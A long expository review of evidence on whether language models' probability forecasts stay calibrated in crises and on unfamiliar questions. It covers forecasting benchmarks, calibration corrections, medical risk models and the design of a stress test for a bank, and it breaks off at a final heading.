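No analysis of a season without a crisis can show how a forecaster behaves during one. Suppose events that would change the status quo happen 10% of the time in calm periods and 40% of the time in turbulent ones. A forecaster who always says 10% will be perfectly calibrated in every calm season, but 30 percentage points too low in turbulent ones.

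Metaculus's standard prompt encourages forecasts of this kind by instructing the model to lean towards no change, because change is usually slow. This is usually sound advice, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring resolved to No. In a crisis, however, it could lead the model to give further change too low a probability. Metaculus used this prompt for its own 65 bots, none of which finished in the top ten, so the best bots may not share the tendency.

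Scores on the shared spring questions are weak evidence that surprises did not hurt the bots more than the professionals. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, and a large win usually means that the other side gave the actual outcome a low probability. The scores don't show whether the surprises came from unusual conditions.

A fair test would sort the questions by something known in advance, such as whether a war had already begun. Sorting them by whether the status quo changed would be unfair, because that sorts them by outcome.

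Dominus comes closest to this by sorting ForecastBench questions by their market price. The average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so questions that were almost settled dominate the average. These questions are a weak test of how well forecasters judge rare events. Giving a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is 3% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, while Cassi's lead over the market averaged 0.022.

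Researchers could use conditional questions, such as how likely a recession would be if a large bank failed, to test a model without waiting for a crisis. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected that the systems had gradually improved since then, but still thought they were behind top superforecasters. A model that does well on ordinary questions may therefore not do as well on questions about what would happen in a crisis.

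### Calibration on prediction-market questions

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured calibration with KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on future events. Five models answered 300 questions that closed within a 46-day period in October and November 2025. The models received each question and its resolution rules, but no news. Nel reports expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse.

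Much of the reported error probably arose because the model gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose. The prompt required a yes-or-no answer and then the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50 on 299 of the 300 questions, but only 40% of the events happened. If it had also answered "yes" to all 299, only about 40% of its answers would have been right. In fact, 65% were right, so it must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in that "no". The scoring would count a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes".

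We can check for this by treating each model's numbers as probabilities of "yes" and calculating how often they fell on the right side of 50%. That share should roughly match the model's share of right answers. The last column gives the average confidence in either direction, so a 10% forecast counts as 90% confidence in "no".

| Model | Reported ECE | Right answers | Numbers on the right side of 50% | Average confidence |
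|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 69% | 66% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 64% | 46% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 66% | 52% | 82% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 67% | 51% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 65% | 41% | 80% |

Only Claude's numbers are consistent with its answers, so for the other models it is safer to compare average confidence with the share of correct answers. By that measure, all five models were overconfident, Claude by about 5 points and the others by 9 to 16. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, 28% of its answers were wrong. That is a serious error, but much smaller than the 62-point gap Nel reports for the same confidence range.

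The same misunderstanding affects Nel's finding that only Claude beat the base rate, and it weakens the conclusion about reasoning. Metaculus found the opposite pattern for overall accuracy. It ran eight models at a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one.

Claude's forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Events it gave less than a 10% chance (5.4% on average) happened in 7 of 36 cases, and events it gave more than a 90% chance happened in 14 of 20. In the simulated city, every model instead gave rare events too high a probability. A forecaster with random errors can produce both results, seeming too cautious when events are grouped by their true probability, as Lee and colleagues did, and overconfident when they are grouped by forecast, as Nel did.

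The KalshiBench categories are too small to show whether calibration depends on conditions. The sample has eight questions on financial markets, six on world affairs and four on economics. Claude got two of the four economics questions right, so one more right answer would have raised its accuracy from 50% to 75%. The questions also all come from the same six or seven weeks.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on a larger sample of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. The models were given only the question. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 from always forecasting the base rate. Of the two older Qwen models, the larger scored about the same as the base-rate forecast and the smaller scored worse.

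In these results, more capable models weren't consistently more accurate. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 0.024, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.1 by 0.009. The other comparisons among Claude models showed no significant difference.

Scores differ more between subjects than between Claude models, but most of the relevant subjects are again small.

| Subject | Questions | Range of Brier scores, six models | Approximate margin of error for one model |
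|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 14 | 0.101–0.218 | ±0.10 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102–0.229 | ±0.07 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.165–0.220 | ±0.05 |
| Weather | 115 | 0.123–0.210 | ±0.04 |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.164–0.203 | ±0.03 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195–0.229 | ±0.02 |

The margins are estimates that assume errors vary as much within each subject as in the whole sample. For finance, the margin is several times the Claude models' overall lead over the base rate. A low Brier score on a subject can also come from easy questions rather than good calibration.

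Li and colleagues also compared questions that resolved by the end of 2024 with those that resolved after June 2025, to see how models forecast after their training data ends. All six models scored slightly better on the later questions, so there is no sign of a sudden decline, but the two sets may differ in difficulty. The paper dates the end of training data for three of the Claude models to July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026, so some of the later questions were not new to them. The comparison also groups all later questions together, so it can't show whether forecasts worsen as the training data ages.

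One change in the Claude models' results does suggest a problem with new events. On the earlier questions, the models did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on others, but on the later questions they did worse on the heavily traded ones. Li and colleagues think models can recall prominent events from training but have trouble predicting new ones.

The models' errors also became more alike, with the average correlation between two models' squared errors rising from 0.42 to 0.62. If this holds in a crisis, asking several models would offer less protection against error. But similar errors do not necessarily mean the models share a flaw, because any two forecasters who give an event a 10% chance will both have a large error if it happens.

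*Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (Halldórsson, 2026) compared language models' forecasts with Polymarket prices at different stages of each market and different levels of trading. The prices were more accurate in every comparison.

### What happens when models read the news

A model's training data doesn't cover a crisis that begins after the data ends, so news should help most when conditions change. Karkar and Chopra tested this in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2026) with 150 market questions from January to July 2025. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered each question first without news, then with up to ten news excerpts from before the question was created.

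The table gives the share of right answers, averaged over the four models.

| Subject (25 questions each) | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

With news, GPT-5 answered 99 of the 150 questions correctly, up from 94, while the other three models each answered three to six fewer correctly. These changes are small, and within a single category, one question changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points.

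Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one:

- *Recency bias.* A model gave the S&P 500 a 34% chance of being above 6,050 on 13 June. After reading about record highs, it raised the chance to 54%, but the index stayed below that level.
- *Too much weight on rumours.* A model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading that such an increase was likely, it switched to "yes" with 65% confidence.
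- *Definition drift.* A question asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The news excerpts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered about that instead.

Recency bias and rumours are the most relevant to a crisis, when news is plentiful and often wrong. But giving recent news great weight is the right response when conditions really have changed. To tell whether the models overreact, one would also have to count the cases in which news corrected a wrong answer. In finance, news corrected more errors than it introduced. Jev, the model that forecast falls in the Nasdaq-100, had the opposite problem and hardly reacted to the headlines about tariffs in April 2025.

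The paper also reports Brier scores and calibration errors, but some of the probabilities used to calculate them can't be probabilities of "yes". GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If it had given "yes" a probability of at least 50% whenever it answered "yes", and at most 50% whenever it answered "no", its score could not have been worse than 0.34. As in KalshiBench, some of the probabilities are probably the model's confidence in its answer, whether that was "yes" or "no".

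### Whether people do better in a crisis

Good Judgment's superforecasters provide the clearest example of people keeping their judgment under stress. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices implied a much higher chance than before that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters correctly left their forecasts almost unchanged, because the Federal Reserve had given no sign of changing course.

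Good Judgment argues that an AI system that relies on market prices would have moved with the market. As evidence, it cites a *Financial Times* test of an AI system's forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. The system was about as accurate as the market, and its explanations cited market-based forecasts. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters' probability of a cut was 100%, the market's was a little over 90%, and the AI system's was briefly below 90%.

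This is a plausible weakness, but there is little evidence for it. Good Judgment itself chose the 2023 episode, and no AI system made forecasts for comparison. The same habit of waiting for an official signal would make forecasts worse in a crisis where policy changed suddenly. One rate cut also can't show that 100% was a better forecast than 90%, since both favored the correct outcome and a 100% forecast rules out any surprise.

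People also forecast poorly in unusual conditions in several of the studies described earlier. Human forecasters' ranges for UK COVID-19 cases contained the actual outcome far less often than they should have, and so did finance executives' ranges for the stock market. GPT-4o's ranges for individual stocks came much closer to their intended rate. Replacing a person with a model therefore doesn't necessarily mean giving up good calibration, though the executives and GPT-4o forecast different things, so these results don't show that the model would beat the executives in a crash.

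Top human and AI forecasters can also be wrong in the same direction when a field changes quickly. Alexander reports that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year, and AI then solved one of these famous open problems in mathematics. One such miss could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain that way. Some of the experts Alexander consulted do not think AI is a special case. If it is, a tournament that scores AI systems only against people would not reveal the shared error.

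## Confidence in answers when the type of question changes

Changing the type of question lets researchers test a model's probabilities in unfamiliar conditions without waiting for a financial crisis. They usually take one set of questions with known answers and use it either to train a model to state its confidence or to fit a correction to the confidence it already gives. They then measure calibration on another subject, language or level of difficulty. In tests from 2026, corrections fitted after training often helped much less on new questions, and some made calibration worse. Calibration held up better when models had learned to state their confidence during training.

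For these questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right.

### One correction for every question

The standard correction is temperature scaling. A model gives each possible answer i a raw score zᵢ, and the correction divides every score by the same number τ, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities:

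pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

A temperature (τ) above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. With two possible answers and τ = 2, odds of 19 to 1 shrink to their square root, about 4.4 to 1, so 95% confidence becomes 81%. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Researchers choose the τ that gives the best log score on questions with known answers.

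Temperature scaling is limited because it uses the same temperature for every question. Suppose a model is 95% confident in its answers on both history and chemistry, but is right 81% of the time in history and 95% in chemistry. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 81% in both subjects, which is correct for history but 14 points too low for chemistry.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) studied this in classifiers, programs that sort images, texts or other data into categories. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. A temperature fitted on clean images worked well on other clean images. On distorted images it was still better than no correction, but the calibration error rose sharply as the distortion got stronger. But when the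 researchers scrambled some of the input data for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, the correction made its Brier score worse.

Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks performed best in most of these tests, and averaging five gave most of the benefit. Larger networks were no better calibrated under moderate or strong distortion.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, found the same weakness in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All four had been trained on human preferences, which often leaves models overconfident. The researchers tested them on multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and other subjects, after fitting the temperature either on similar questions or on Alpaca, a general collection of questions and answers. The table gives the ECE on the multiple-choice test.

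| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

OLMo 2 kept almost all of the improvement when the questions changed, and Mistral kept about a fifth. For Llama-3.1 and Vicuna, calibration was worse with the transferred temperature than with no temperature scaling. This could happen if the temperature was below 1, which would make an overconfident model more overconfident, or far above 1, which would push the model's confidence well below its accuracy. The change of format may also have caused part of the damage, since Alpaca's answers are free text and the test answers are letters.

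### A correction based on agreement

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, developed a correction that doesn't need an answer key. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers each question twice, and the researchers record whether the two answers agree.
2. They give the first answer a score. This is either the average probability that the model assigned to the words it wrote, or a score that a small statistical model learns from the language model's internal state.
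3. They fit a curve that converts the score into the share of pairs that agree. The curve can stay level or rise, but never falls.
4. For a new question, the model answers only once, and the curve converts the score into a confidence.

A model's consistency is hard to estimate from one pair of answers, but many pairs with similar scores give a good estimate. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake is consistent, so it will get a high confidence even though it is wrong. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only agreement between answers, and it no longer applies once the type of question changes.

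Zollo and colleagues tested nine models on two sets of math problems and six of those models on three sets of general questions. The table shows the average ECE when the correction came from the same set as the test and when it came from another set of the same kind.

| Source of the confidence | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, other set | General, same set | General, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
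| Word probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Word probabilities, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

The uncorrected probabilities were consistently too high. On general questions, correction kept a little over half of its benefit for word probabilities and about three quarters for the learned score. In mathematics, correction barely improved the learned score and made the word probabilities worse. Zollo and colleagues correctly conclude that the learned score is more robust.

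A difference in difficulty probably explains much of the loss. The nine models got an average of 91% right on one set of mathematics problems and 78% on the other. A correction that mostly reflects how often the model succeeds on the easier set will be about 12 points too high on the harder one, and a correction based on the harder set will be about 12 points too low on the easier one.

Changing the language harmed calibration less. When the researchers fitted the correction on some of eight languages and tested it on the others, the ECE was 0.081 for word probabilities and 0.076 for the learned score, compared with 0.135 without a correction.

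The last row of the table hardly changes because its method has no fitted values that could go out of date. The model answers each new question another 100 times, and its confidence is the share of those answers that match the first. The drawback is that each question requires 100 extra answers.

### Confidence learned during training

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models from the company Cohere to state their confidence twice, once after reading the question and again after reasoning and answering. During training, a model attempted each mathematics problem several times. For each stated confidence p, it received a reward of

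1 − (p − t)²

For the confidence before reasoning, the target t is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the confidence after answering, t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score, so a model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. The researchers also rewarded right answers, because otherwise a model could get the full calibration reward by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

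The training problems were all in mathematics. The table shows the ECE of the confidence after answering, on mathematics and three other sets of questions.

| Questions | 7B model, before training | 7B model, after | 30B model, before training | 30B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 |
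| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 |

Training removed 87% of the smaller model's calibration error in mathematics and 59% to 78% elsewhere. For the larger model, it removed 84% in mathematics and 55% to 90% elsewhere. The 90% is for GPQA, which has only 198 questions, so a few percentage points could be luck. Much more of the improvement remained when the type of question changed than with most of the fitted corrections.

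After training, the calibration error on SimpleQA is still large and is due to overconfidence. The smaller model got only 5% of these questions right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.296 implies an average confidence of about 25% to 35%, down from about 70% before training.

#### Why good calibration at home can mislead

Finlay and colleagues also trained versions of the models with other rewards. When they rewarded the 30B model only for right answers, its accuracy and calibration error imply that it was nearly 100% confident on every set of questions, including the one where it was right 5% of the time.

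In another version of the method, the model gave its confidence only before reasoning. The 30B model then had an ECE of 0.023 in mathematics, almost the same as with the full method. But its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its results on all four sets are consistent with giving about 80% confidence on every question. That confidence would be close to its 83% accuracy in mathematics but about 76 points too high on SimpleQA. The constant 10% forecast of a market fall in the first section fails in the same way when the share of crisis days changes.

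Even a model that tells questions apart can look better calibrated on familiar types of question than it is on others. The researchers swapped the two targets, so that the confidence after answering had to match the share of successful attempts. For the 7B model, this gave a slightly lower ECE in mathematics (0.024 instead of 0.028) but a much higher one on SimpleQA (0.529 instead of 0.296). A test on mathematics alone would therefore have favored the swapped targets.

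Finlay and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence before reasoning teaches a model to use signs of difficulty in the question itself. Consistent with this, the 7B model's confidence on new subjects changed little between the two estimates, rising by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and falling by 4 points when it was wrong. Much of the final confidence therefore seems to depend on the question alone.

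#### Training a model to be less certain

Jin and colleagues also tried changing the model itself. They trained it to give right answers while making its probabilities less concentrated on one answer. After training on Alpaca, all four models had a lower ECE on the multiple-choice test than without any correction. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy also fell, from 60% to 52%.

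Training on similar multiple-choice questions instead gave a worse ECE for Mistral (0.253) and Llama-3.1 (0.175, compared with 0.105 after Alpaca). So the method seems to work mainly by lowering confidence, not by learning how reliable the model is on a given kind of question. This helps if the model is overconfident, but would probably leave an underconfident model worse calibrated.

### Medical risk estimates in new hospitals and periods

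A change of hospital or year resembles a crisis more than a change of exam subject does, because both the patients and their treatment can change. But there is little evidence on how accurate language models' risk estimates remain after such changes. *CURA* (2026) notes that most studies of clinical language models measure how well the models separate high-risk from low-risk patients and pay little attention to calibration.

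Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, come closest to a full test. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol written descriptions of patients with one of five cancers and asked it to predict their survival. One group of patients came from the public MSK-CHORD dataset and the other from the private records of the Providence hospital network. For comparison, they trained a random survival forest, a type of statistical model, separately for each cancer and each group.

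For lung cancer, the language model's predictions missed by an average of 2.35 years in MSK-CHORD and 4.70 years in Providence. Survival in Providence was harder to predict to within a given number of years. The statistical model's error also doubled, from 2.17 to 4.32 years, even though it had trained on Providence patients. The language model's error was 8% to 9% larger than the statistical model's in both groups of patients, so the doubling doesn't indicate a failure to transfer.

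The language model's calibration was poor in both groups. Its average survival curves were close to the truth for the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence, but then fell too low for nearly every cancer. It failed a formal calibration test in at least eight of the ten combinations of cancer and group. (The paper's results section reports failures in all ten, but its discussion section excludes colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence.) Local training didn't guarantee good calibration, since the statistical model passed for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD but only for pancreatic cancer in Providence.

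The language model was too pessimistic in both groups, so a correction fitted in one might help in the other, but the researchers did not try this. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, a GPT model was also pessimistic, identifying about 94% of the patients who died in hospital but only 22% of those who survived.

Other studies of language models do not show whether their probability estimates stay as accurate in a new hospital. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 at two hospitals. Its Brier scores were 0.251 and 0.219, compared with 0.134 and 0.042 for models trained on local data. But GPT-4 predicted discharge at one hospital and transfer to intensive care at the other, so the difference between its two scores does not show the effect of changing hospitals.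 In *TRIAGE* (2026), reinforcement learning cut a language model's average ECE on medical data from 0.180 to 0.038, but this does not show that the improvement would carry over to a new hospital.

#### Evidence from conventional models

Conventional medical models provide better evidence of what happens to a correction when it is applied to new data. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a correction to predicted death risks, fitted on intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, a dataset from one Boston hospital. On a separate dataset, eICU-CRD, the corrected risks were no longer well calibrated because they were too extreme. Where two patients' predicted odds of death differed by a factor of ten, their actual odds differed by a factor of only about five. The correction still kept most of its benefit, cutting the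 Brier score on the new dataset from 0.174 to 0.088, compared with 0.105 for always forecasting the average death rate.

The direction of the error can also change from one dataset to another. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* fitted a temperature on MIMIC-IV and applied it to three other datasets. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the predictions were too low in one dataset and too high in the other two, so no single further adjustment would correct all three.

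*Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* reports a test of a conventional model's risk estimates across the waves of the COVID-19 pandemic. The model predicted the risk of dying within 45 days for hospital patients in Barcelona. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a language model.

| Wave | Patients | Average predicted risk | Observed deaths |
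|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,071 | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| Second | 181 | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Third | 366 | 23.5% | 19.4% |
| All three | 1,618 | 19.8% | 20.0% |

The predictions were almost exactly right on average, but too low in the first wave and too high in the third. The gaps were modest, and the gap in the third wave, which had 366 patients, has a margin of error of about 4 points. Still, chance would not easily explain the difference between waves (p = 0.016). The model's ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients did not change significantly.

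Later patients seemed to be at higher risk based on their records, but about as many of them died as before. Treatment may have improved, making the same symptoms less dangerous. If so, the change would not have been visible in any patient's own record.

### Recognising a strange question and recognising a crisis

When researchers switch a model's test questions from mathematics to obscure facts, the world stays the same and only the model's chance of answering correctly changes. The wording of the question often signals this change. For example, a model that tends to be wrong about minor historical figures can learn to lower its confidence when a question contains an unfamiliar name.

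A forecasting question can read the same before a crash as in a calm year. Zając and Dyrek asked Jev the same question about the Nasdaq-100 every Friday, so any sign of danger had to come from the accompanying headlines or prices. If those show nothing unusual yet, even a model that is good at recognising hard questions has no reason to lower its confidence.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, make a similar distinction. A model can observe some changes through the text, but others concern facts that the text leaves out or that the model's internal representation loses. The usual adjustments for a shift reweight old data to resemble the new, which corrects only for changes the model can observe. Lin and colleagues show that the remaining error in the estimated loss is at most

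ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Researchers can calculate σ and ν from the data. σ measures how poorly the text predicts the model's loss, and ν measures how heavily the old data need reweighting. The other three terms describe the missing facts. C_Y is large if those facts would help predict the loss, C_D is large if they differ between the old and new conditions, and ρ is large if the same facts do both. Nobody can calculate these three terms without the missing facts, so researchers have to assume plausible values. The bound also does not cover concept shift, because it requires outcomes to depend on the full set of facts in the same way as before.

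Asking a model the same question many times is also less useful for forecasts than for factual questions. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge to answer a factual question, it often gives several different answers, so disagreement among them is a sign that it may be wrong. In forecasting, a model can repeat the same wrong forecast every time. For example, the market returns that Pele and colleagues sampled from GPT-4 and GPT-4o varied far too little.

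Good calibration on unfamiliar questions is weak evidence that a model will be calibrated when a crisis begins. It may be stronger evidence once the crisis is in the news, because the model's input can then include reports that conditions have changed. Poor calibration on unfamiliar questions is more informative. If a correction works on one set of mathematics problems but fails on another, it has failed under a mild change, and a bank or health agency would need separate evidence before relying on it in a crisis.

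## Designing a stress test for a model's probability judgments

A stress test for probability judgments compares a model's forecasts with outcomes separately in calm and crisis conditions, then checks whether any difference in calibration is larger than chance would produce. Researchers should settle the design before seeing results, because they could otherwise adjust nearly every choice to get the answer they hoped for.

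### The judgment and its use

Suppose a bank asks a language model every Friday for the probability that a share index will fall by more than 3% over the next week. A week's insurance costs 20 and an uninsured fall costs 100, so the bank should buy insurance whenever the probability is above 20%. If the model gives 18% when the true probability is 30%, the bank goes uninsured when it should have bought insurance, whereas an estimate of 2% instead of 4% doesn't change its decision. If the bank were instead deciding how much capital to hold, it would need quantile forecasts, and the test would have to use those.

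The test should cover the exact system the bank will use, including the prompt, the news it supplies and the number of questions per prompt. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers in which some did not describe the software around the model, so nobody could tell which system had produced the score.

The forecast periods should not overlap. If the bank asked every week about the next four weeks, consecutive forecasts would share three of those weeks, and one bad week would count as four failures.

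### Defining a crisis with earlier data

The analyst must label crises by a rule that uses only data available before each forecast, and should fix that rule in advance, as Han and Lin did with their VIX thresholds of 20 and 30. The bank could call a week stressed if the VIX closed at 30 or above on the Thursday before the forecast. For an epidemic, the rule could be that reported cases have doubled in three weeks.

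The rule should use figures as first published. Agencies often revise economic statistics and case counts, and official US recession dates come out months after a recession starts. A rule based on revised figures or official recession dates would therefore use information that forecasters didn't have at the time.

A rule of this kind always labels a crisis late. The week of the first shock counts as calm because nothing had happened yet when the model made its forecast. Results for the stressed weeks therefore measure how well the model adjusts to a crisis already under way, and any failure to anticipate one is counted in the calm weeks. To study the early phase separately, the analyst also needs a rule for when a crisis starts. Han and Lin start a new episode when a stressed day follows 20 days without stress.

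A lower threshold gives more cases, but milder ones. In Han and Lin's data, 156 days followed a VIX close of 30 or above, and 886 followed a close of 20 or above. An analyst who tries several thresholds and reports the worst result will often find a failure by chance, so the plan should name one main threshold and treat any others as secondary.

### Live questions, past crises and simulations

The test should include every week that the rule covers, not just famous crashes. It should also include companies that no longer exist. If a test of default forecasts covers only surviving firms, none of them default, and even a well-calibrated 5% forecast looks too high. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 conference papers and found that only 1.2% discussed this problem, known as survivorship bias.

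| Source of cases | Could the model remember the outcomes? | Supply of crises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live questions | No | Whatever happens during the test | Years may pass without a crisis |
| Past crises | Yes | Many, available at once | A good result may come from memory |
| Simulations | No | As many as researchers generate | The simulator may not resemble the real world |

Live questions provide the most convincing evidence, but they take the longest. The markets in Han and Lin's study went through 13 stress episodes in 14 years, while AI companies replace their models every few months. By the time a live test has covered enough crises, the model that made the first forecasts will be out of use. Simulations are fast, and replaying them reveals the true probabilities, so they are a good first check of whether a model adjusts its forecasts to a crisis at all.

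#### Models that remember what happened

Past crises are a flawed stress test because models' training data already includes how they ended. In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past economic statistics without internet access. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 for inflation. Its answers for economic growth were less precise, with a typical error of about 1 point, but still followed the booms and recessions well.

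Telling a model to ignore information from its training data does not reliably work. Crane and colleagues asked a model for each quarter's growth as first published and told it not to use any later information. If it had followed the instruction, its errors should have been unrelated to surprises in the next quarter, measured as the gap between actual growth and the median professional forecast.

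A simple comparison showed no relationship, but one appeared when Crane and colleagues controlled for current growth, past growth and forecasters' expected growth. When the next quarter's growth was 1 point higher than expected, the model's estimate for the current quarter was 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989 and 0.16 points higher in 1990–2024, excluding 2020. With 2020 included, the relationship over the whole period was not distinguishable from zero. They call this evidence preliminary.

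In a second experiment, the model had to forecast the next quarter as if it were living at the time. Its forecasts were only modestly less accurate than its answers when it could use everything it knew, and they were often slightly better than the professionals'. Leaked knowledge of later events is a more natural explanation for the small loss of accuracy, though the model might simply be a good forecaster. Crane and colleagues also recount an earlier finding that GPT-4 sometimes mentioned Covid when asked to identify risks in company calls from before the pandemic.

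A model's memory of its training data is likely to distort a stress test more in crises than in calm periods, because people write far more about crises. A model trained on accounts of the crash of autumn 2008 may assign a higher probability to a fall in those weeks, and so seem well calibrated under stress. Passing a test on past crises is therefore weak evidence that a model's judgments hold up in a crisis. Failing is stronger evidence that they don't, but it isn't conclusive, since a vague memory of a crash could also make a model too pessimistic about the weeks in which the market recovered.

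Searching the web can leak outcomes too. Kong and colleagues note that editors update pages without changing the publication date, and that search engines rank old pages using clicks and links that came later. They recommend searching archived copies with a known date. They also warn that models sometimes know about events after their stated training cutoff, so a model may already know the answers to questions from the first months after that date.

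#### Masking names and dates

A common precaution is to hide what the data describe. The bank could call the index "Series A", number the weeks, rescale prices to start at 100 and remove headlines that identify the period. Crane and colleagues list studies that hid company names or other details, but don't test whether hiding them prevents recall. Mohanty's headline experiment, described earlier, kept the exact dates and had no masked version, so even a good result could have come from the model's memory.

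Masking can fail because a model may identify a famous crash from the numbers alone. Researchers can test for this by asking the model to guess the market and year, and can then report results separately for the cases it identified.

Masking can also remove information that a real forecaster would have. In the experiments by Merrill and colleagues, naming the country and date greatly improved the ranking of capable models on COVID-19, but it was unclear how much of the improvement came from memory. Running masked and named versions on events from before and after the training cutoff would help to show this. If naming helps only before the cutoff, the gain probably comes from memory, but if it helps equally afterwards, the names supply useful background.

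Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a known date, so the training data contains no later outcomes. But Crane and colleagues note that these models are much smaller than commercial ones, so results from them may not apply to the model a bank would use.

### A calm control and simple baselines

The test should use the same index, question, prompt and forecast period for calm and stressed weeks. Otherwise, a difference between the two groups could come from the task. The experiment on broken exponential growth had this weakness because it included no exponential series that kept growing.

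A good control should also match the size of the forecasts. Suppose the model's forecasts average 5% in calm weeks and 18% in stressed weeks, but falls follow 30% of the stressed weeks. The model may underestimate risk specifically in crises, or it may do so whenever risk is high. To distinguish the two, the analyst can check the calm weeks in which the forecast was also about 18%. If falls followed 30% of those weeks too, the error depends on the size of the forecast, and the same correction would work in calm and stressed weeks.

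The baselines should include the long-run frequency of falls, their frequency in earlier stressed weeks, and a statistical model such as GARCH. Xu and colleagues describe older statistical methods as strong competitors that need little compute. They also cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

A cheap preliminary check can show whether the full test is worth running. Mohanty proposes changing the input over a realistic range and measuring the largest change in the forecast:

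D = max |f(x, s) − f(x, s′)|

Here f is the forecast, x is the ordinary inputs, and s and s′ are two values of the input under study. If D is below a threshold chosen in advance, the forecast hardly depends on that input. D was zero for Mohanty's formulas, so this check would have saved the $16.17 spent on scoring later headlines. The bank could run the same check by giving its model one set of calm data and one set of crisis data. If the forecast barely changes between the two, it can't be calibrated in both regimes unless falls are equally common in both.

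### Why scoring only the crises rewards alarmists

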